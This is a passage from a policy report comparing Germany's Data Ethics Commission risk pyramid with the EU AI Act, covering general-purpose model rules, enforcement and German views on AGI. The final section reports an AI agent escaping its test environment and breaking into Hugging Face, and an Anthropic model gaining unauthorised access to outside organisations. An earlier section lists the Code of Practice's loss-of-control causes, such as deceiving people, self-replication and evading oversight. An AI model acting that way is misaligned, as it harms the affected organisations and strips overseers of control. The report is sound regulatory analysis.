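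None of the eight bans concerns a system that people can no longer control. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, the example Hansen gave for Level 5, if their purpose is exclusively military. The rules for general-purpose AI models, added during the negotiations, are separate from the four levels.

### The consumer federation's scorecards

vzbv, the consumer federation whose head had sat on the Data Ethics Commission, checked repeatedly what the government and the European Commission had done with the recommendations. vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020), dated 29 April, covered ten topics and rated each on a five-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". It separately noted whether work had not begun, had begun or was complete. Seven of the ten topics concerned algorithmic systems:

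| Topic | Rating in April 2020 |
|---|---|
| Stricter rules for profiling and quality standards | Hardly implemented |
| Regulation graded by risk | Hardly implemented |
| Labelling of algorithmic systems | Hardly implemented |
| Individual explanations of decisions | Not implemented |
| Published risk assessments | Not implemented |
| Documentation and logging | Partly implemented |
| National centre of competence | Not implemented |

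On graded regulation, vzbv criticised the White Paper's binary approach, its restriction to certain sectors and its narrow idea of harm, which left out economic losses and effects on society. One of its examples was software that analyses people's social media posts to help decide whether they may use an online marketplace. A low rating was almost unavoidable after only six months, with no bill yet to assess.

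The German government had replied to Brussels by the time of the second *Evaluierung*, on 12 October 2020. vzbv welcomed the government's call for finer distinctions but noted that the government had not backed all five levels. It found the government just as cautious as the European Commission on transparency, because the reply said only that further labelling duties "may be necessary". vzbv suspected that business had put strong pressure on both the government and the Commission, but offered no evidence beyond the positions they had taken.

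vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021), published on 26 October, was the first to assess the proposed AI Act. The binary scheme had gone, but vzbv called the new one unbalanced and full of gaps. The bans covered too few applications, and so did the high-risk list. Systems that could cost consumers a great deal of money were largely missing, such as "lie detectors" used by insurers. There was still no duty to publish risk assessments. vzbv did see a chance that the new market surveillance authority, which would test high-risk systems for other regulators, could do the work of the centre of competence if Germany equipped it well. Table.Media's *VZBV criticizes incomplete implementation of DEK recommendations* (2021) reported a "mixed picture", which was kinder than vzbv's own conclusion that both governments had fallen well short.

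The scorecards are useful because they compare particular recommendations with particular plans. They are a biased measure of influence, however, because vzbv helped write the recommendations, chose which ones to score and represents consumers. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) also regretted that the Data Ethics Commission's proposals had hardly entered the government's data strategy, but that office had held a seat on the Commission too. None of the ten topics was about catastrophic risk, so even full marks would not have meant protection against it.

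### Other possible origins of the EU's approach

The European Commission could have taken the idea of grading rules by risk from sources other than the Data Ethics Commission. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), points to EU product safety law, whose current framework dates from 2008, and to the GDPR, which requires organisations to assess the impact of risky data processing. The high-risk part of the AI Act closely resembles product safety law. In both, a provider checks a product against set requirements, often using technical standards, and then puts it on the market. The Data Ethics Commission's licences and live interfaces belong to a different tradition, in which an authority monitors or approves an activity.

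The European Commission stated in the White Paper that its list of duties for high-risk applications took into account the guidelines on trustworthy AI from the EU's High-Level Expert Group. The group published these guidelines in April 2019, six months before the Opinion, and named seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. When the European Commission mentioned the German pyramid, it did not say that the list took the pyramid into account.

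The timing also weakens the case for crediting the Germans with the basic idea. As Gil Gasiola notes, the European Commission was already writing about an "impact-based approach" in a 2019 communication, published in the same month as the guidelines. EU law also requires legislation to be proportionate. Once lawmakers choose a broad definition of AI, they can hardly put the same burden on a spam filter and a surgical robot, so they need graded rules. The Data Ethics Commission had an even broader unit of regulation and faced the same problem, so the two bodies could have arrived at graded rules separately.

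German influence is more plausible for the features that the White Paper lacked, namely more than two risk levels and an explicit ban at the top. Even there, the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment described its preferred option as a framework for high-risk applications with voluntary codes of conduct for all others, which is still close to the White Paper's two classes of 2020. The most cautious reading is that the Data Ethics Commission helped to make a graded scheme with bans a respectable option, mainly through the German government, while the AI Act's regulatory mechanisms came from EU product law and the expert group.

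### Why a pyramid describes the AI Act badly

The shared picture may also exaggerate the similarity. Gil Gasiola argues that a pyramid would describe the Act correctly only if every system belonged to exactly one level and that level determined its rules. On this account, "limited risk" is not a level, because its transparency duties apply alongside the other rules. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, can be high-risk and still have to tell them that it is a machine.

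The pyramid also leaves out a level that Gil Gasiola calls "non-high risk". It covers systems that are used in a listed area, such as recruitment, but pose no significant risk because they only do a minor preparatory task. These systems are exempt from the main high-risk duties and have a small set of rules of their own. The bans have exceptions too, either because lawmakers weighed competing interests or because a particular use lacks the excessive risk that justified the ban. A system can therefore move from the top of the pyramid to a lower level, which the diagram does not show.

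Gil Gasiola would replace the pyramid with a binary decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads each system to one set of rules. Is it an AI system in the legal sense? Does it fall under a ban, and if so, does an exception apply? Is its use on the high-risk list, and does it pose a significant risk? Answering these questions means searching through legal lists and exceptions, without having to estimate the total harm a system could do.

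The German scheme fits a pyramid better, because it sorts all systems by their potential for harm and adds duties from one level to the next. It doesn't fit perfectly either, because the duty to label machines that people might mistake for humans applies at every level. Gil Gasiola found the same kind of parallel duty in the AI Act.

### The high-risk rules after the Digital Omnibus

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that most resembles the middle of the German pyramid. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus or AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, had been due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built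 into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) attributes the delay to the need for technical standards, which providers will use to work out how to comply. This is a practical drawback of the product safety approach, because a company cannot easily assess its own system against requirements that nobody has yet spelled out.

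The same amendment added bans to the top level. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, describes new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, but the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to a company selling software that ranks job applicants for another year.

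## How frontier AI risk entered EU law and the German debate, 2023 to 2026

The European Commission designed its 2021 proposal for AI systems with a specific purpose. A company building software to rank job applicants could find recruitment on the list of high-risk uses and look up its duties. The maker of a large language model could not do this, because the same model might rank applicants, write poems or explain chemistry, and the maker often would not know which. This gap became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating.

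The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, alongside the four risk levels for systems, because companies that build applications cannot manage all the risks of the models they use. A recruitment firm that rents access to a model can only test how the model ranks applicants. It cannot inspect the training or remove a dangerous ability, and it has no reason to check whether the model could also help somebody make a pathogen. Treating every general-purpose model as high-risk would have been too strict, since most uses are harmless.

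### Germany's position in late 2023

The German government resisted binding rules for models. In a joint paper in November 2023, Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct for foundation models, the usual term at the time for general-purpose models. Developers would publish model cards, which briefly describe a model's capabilities and limits, and would face no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that the risks lay in the applications and that the EU should regulate those rather than the technology itself.

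The argument had a German precedent, because the Data Ethics Commission had also classified applications in the settings where they were used. But the Commission had used it to justify binding rules for AI and much other software, whereas the three governments used it to argue against binding rules for models.

Industrial policy also played a part. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two start-ups that hoped to compete with the American laboratories. The legal scholar Martin Ebers says the two governments successfully lobbied to set the threshold for the strictest duties high enough to exempt both companies. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding rules for all general-purpose models and additional ones for the most capable. Germany therefore failed to prevent binding rules, though it may have secured a more favourable threshold.

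### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The stricter duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's maker to the firms and people who use it.

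The Data Ethics Commission had already counted harm to society as a whole when judging severity. But an assessor now starts with what a model can do, before anyone has decided what it is for.

Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). That would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, between 11 and 12 days. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may come before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

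Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour in adversarial tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their infrastructure against attack.

### Loss of human control in the Code of Practice

These duties are broad, and the Act's articles do not list particular catastrophes. Recital 110, part of the explanatory preamble, mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. The detail is in a code that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. In its Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, named four risks that a provider must always examine:

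- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including a model deceiving people, replicating itself, resisting changes to its goals, and creating or improving other AI on its own. Providers must also consider whether a model can tell that it is being tested and whether it can evade oversight. The Data Ethics Commission's list of factors included nothing equivalent.

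The provider works out how each risk could come about, evaluates the model and estimates the risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider adds safeguards and starts again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a loop that continues until every identified risk is acceptable. The provider must complete the full procedure before putting the model on the market, but runs lighter checks during development, for instance when training reaches a certain amount of computing. Outside evaluators normally test the model too. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most of these evaluations, and want evaluators to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because safeguards in the public version may mask what the model can do.

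The procedure's central weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two laboratories could face the same small chance of an enormous disaster and reach different decisions, as two assessors could have done under the 2019 pyramid. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, which makes it harder to dismiss a danger for lack of data, but it gives no figure for the maximum acceptable risk.

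The Code is also voluntary, as its chairs stress in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Meta did not. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

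### Ebers's objection

Ebers argues that the systemic-risk rules contradict the risk-based approach the AI Act is supposed to follow. In his view, risk-based law should regulate applications, whatever technology they use, and set duties according to the likelihood and severity of harm. A general-purpose model has no fixed application, so nobody can say precisely which of its risks are systemic. The Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the market or society and leaves out the probability of a particular harm. Ebers also thinks the computing threshold is the wrong measure, because risk also depends on context, design and the quality of training, and some smaller models are as dangerous as larger ones.

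Ebers wrote before the Code was finished, and the final text addresses part of his criticism. It names four risks and requires readers to interpret its list of risks in light of probability and severity, the same two criteria the Data Ethics Commission used. It also makes the depth of assessment proportionate to the risk. The threshold is easier to defend as a way of choosing whom to examine than as a measure of danger, just as a tax office can audit every company above a certain turnover without assuming that large companies cheat more.

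The best reply, though, is that if a model can help somebody build a weapon, or can act against its developers' instructions, the danger exists before the model is used in any application. A risk-based law therefore has to examine the model itself, because that is where the risk arises.

Ebers's criticism of the threshold is more convincing. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss models that deserve attention. The European Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators, which Ebers recommends, but it first has to notice that such models are being missed.

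### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists loss of control among the large-scale harms that providers must address and mentions public concern about AI "acting outside human control".

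The EU can now enforce rules on loss of human control but not yet those on software that ranks job applicants, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The Data Ethics Commission had thought a great deal about such software and would probably have expected the rules on it to be enforceable first.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published in December 2026, Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The office has few staff for this work. A European Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145, including 38 in the AI safety team.

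### German scepticism about AGI

While the EU was writing loss of control into its rules, several prominent German bodies doubted that discussing human-level AI was useful. The German Ethics Council, a standing body that advises parliament and government, published a 300-page opinion on humans and machines on 20 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. Its chair, Buyx (2023), asked in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* whether there could be a strong, independent machine intelligence equal to the human kind and whether future machines could act with intentions in the full sense, and told the press that the short answer was no.

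The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, the Council's deputy chair, gave a longer answer. He argued that human reason is inseparable from having a body, and that people cannot hand their responsibility to a machine or share it with one. The Council treated *Künstliche Intelligenz* as a proper name, with a capital K, to avoid implying that the machines were intelligent. It mainly demanded that AI extend people's scope for action and never replace people, and it applied this demand to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration.

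One can accept all of this and still worry about loss of human control. A chess program can win without intending to in Nida-Rümelin's sense. The Code's definition depends on whether people can direct, modify or shut down a model, and they could lose that ability even if the model has no body or real intentions. The Council's "no" therefore settles less about catastrophic risk than it seems to, although a listener in 2023 could easily have taken it as reassurance.

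Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a short paper of September 2025, is more cautious than dismissive. It notes that there is no agreed definition of AGI and no test for it, and that today's systems are far from it. Three members of the network added their own views. The ethicist Jessica Heesen called superintelligence only an interesting thought experiment. The computer scientist Kristian Kersting wrote that AI systems lack common sense and fail at anything new, and that larger models alone would not lead to AGI. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn thought it unlikely that a superintelligence would want to destroy humanity, but saw danger in the power AI gives to a few people and in the technology's inherent lack of predictability and control.

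Misselhorn's last point is close to the worry behind the Code, but it doesn't rely on science-fiction scenarios. Although the paper doubts that AGI is near, it also lists as an open question how to stop an AGI from escaping human control, or a small group from misusing it. It suggests that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would probably not be enough for a hypothetical AGI that pursued its own goals, and asks whether such a system would need a separate legal regime.

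The firmest rejection came from Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute, in a statement to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia on 5 March 2026. *Unverhältnismäßige KI?* (Rehak, 2026) deals mainly with the energy, water and economics of data centres. Rehak wrote that AGI was purely hypothetical, that nothing indicated current computer architectures could achieve it, and that companies had commercial reasons for talking about it. Rehak classed all existing systems, including large language models, as "narrow" AI, and argued that people's use of these models for all sorts of tasks does not mean the models do them reliably.

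Rehak's evidence on this point includes a 2024 trial for Australia's financial regulator, in which experts found AI summaries so poor that they created extra work. The trial was fair criticism of the models of the time, but it is weak evidence about what models could do in 2026 or later. Rehak's definition of AGI matters even more, because it includes consciousness, motivation and emotions, and a system could do almost every cognitive job better than a person without any of them.

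### Bitkom's call for a national priority

In August 2026 the most urgent warning came from Bitkom, a business association which had once complained that the Data Ethics Commission saw risk even in a drinks machine. Bitkom's *Make AGI preparedness a national priority* described AGI between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, as plausible but not certain. It defined AGI as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, whether or not it is conscious.

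Bitkom used four kinds of evidence and gave the weaknesses of each. In a survey of several thousand AI researchers published in 2024, the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by the 2040s. Some heads of AI companies and leading researchers expected AGI within two to ten years, but company heads have an interest in the answer. The forecasting platform Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by early 2033. The evaluator METR had measured the length of software tasks that AI can complete on its own, based on how long a professional would need for them. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

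The METR trend is the strongest of the four because it rests on measured performance. It is hard to reconcile with Kersting's claim that AI fails at anything new, as is another of Bitkom's examples, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software in April 2026. The METR trend comes from software tasks, but Bitkom adds that METR has found similar exponential growth, at different absolute levels, in mathematics, autonomous driving and answering scientific questions.

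Bitkom listed offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and "loss of control over misaligned AI systems" among the risks of AGI, which are almost exactly the Code's four risks. Bitkom found no sign that the German government had a comprehensive preparedness plan, and said the subject had barely featured in the country's political debate. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, which advises the federal government, touched on the subject in its 2026 report. According to the report, as quoted by Bitkom, some researchers expect general AI around 2040 and others sooner.

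Bitkom's recommendations only partly address the problems it describes. Five of the six key recommendations are about competitiveness: easier rules for data centres, more venture capital, simpler access to data, public spending on AI, and talent. None of these would make an AI system easier to stop, and more computing power might bring the danger closer. Bitkom argues that a country without its own AI will have to accept what the United States or China decides. It had a recent example in the US export order of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and led the company to shut both down at short notice. That is a good argument for independence, but independence does little to keep AI systems under control. Bitkom also pointed out that its measures would be worthwhile even if AGI came late. This is prudent, but it also means that a trade association could have asked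 for most of them without mentioning AGI.

The sixth recommendation, more AI expertise in government, bears directly on catastrophic risk. Germany's National Security Council had decided to set up a German AI Security Institute, and Bitkom wanted it to resemble Britain's, with at least €100 million to start and €75 million a year afterwards. Such an institute could test the most capable models itself, which no German authority had been equipped to do. The federal government had also created an AI Task Force to coordinate its ministries. Bitkom called the task force a first step and wanted it, or a similar body, to address the strategic questions about AGI.

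### A test case: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent powered by two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this an unprecedented security incident. Soares reports that experts saw in it the loss of control over advanced AI systems and the use of models for cyberattacks, two risks that policymakers had long identified. The incident is useful for comparing the two regulatory schemes because the agent was being tested and was not serving customers.

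Under the 2019 pyramid, a regulator would have had to treat the evaluation as the application and OpenAI as its operator. The agent acted on its own and a break-in is hard to undo, so a suspicious assessor might have assigned the evaluation to Level 3, where an authority could refuse permission. But an assessor who accepted the stated purpose would have seen a measurement exercise inside a test environment, with little potential for harm. OpenAI would most likely have had no special duties before the test.

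The systemic-risk rules fit better, if the underlying model is capable enough to fall under them. The provider would have to check the model during development and secure it against "insider threats", which in the Code include AI models as well as disgruntled employees. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days from learning of that involvement to send the AI Office a first report (Samwald et al.). OpenAI had signed up to this. Yet Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That alone does not prove a breach of the Code, because the post may have appeared within the five days.

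The law is less clear about unreleased models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from development. One way to reconcile them is to read the Act as requiring a provider to manage the development risks of any model it later sells, but a laboratory that kept its best model for its own use might then escape the duty. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

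The AI Office has acted as though the rules apply. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office found the documents OpenAI had volunteered insufficient and sent the company a request for information. Anthropic also received one, after one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these cases (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Even on the widest reading, OpenAI would not have needed permission to run the test, because the Act does not require licences for models. The Data Ethics Commission had proposed licences, but only for applications.
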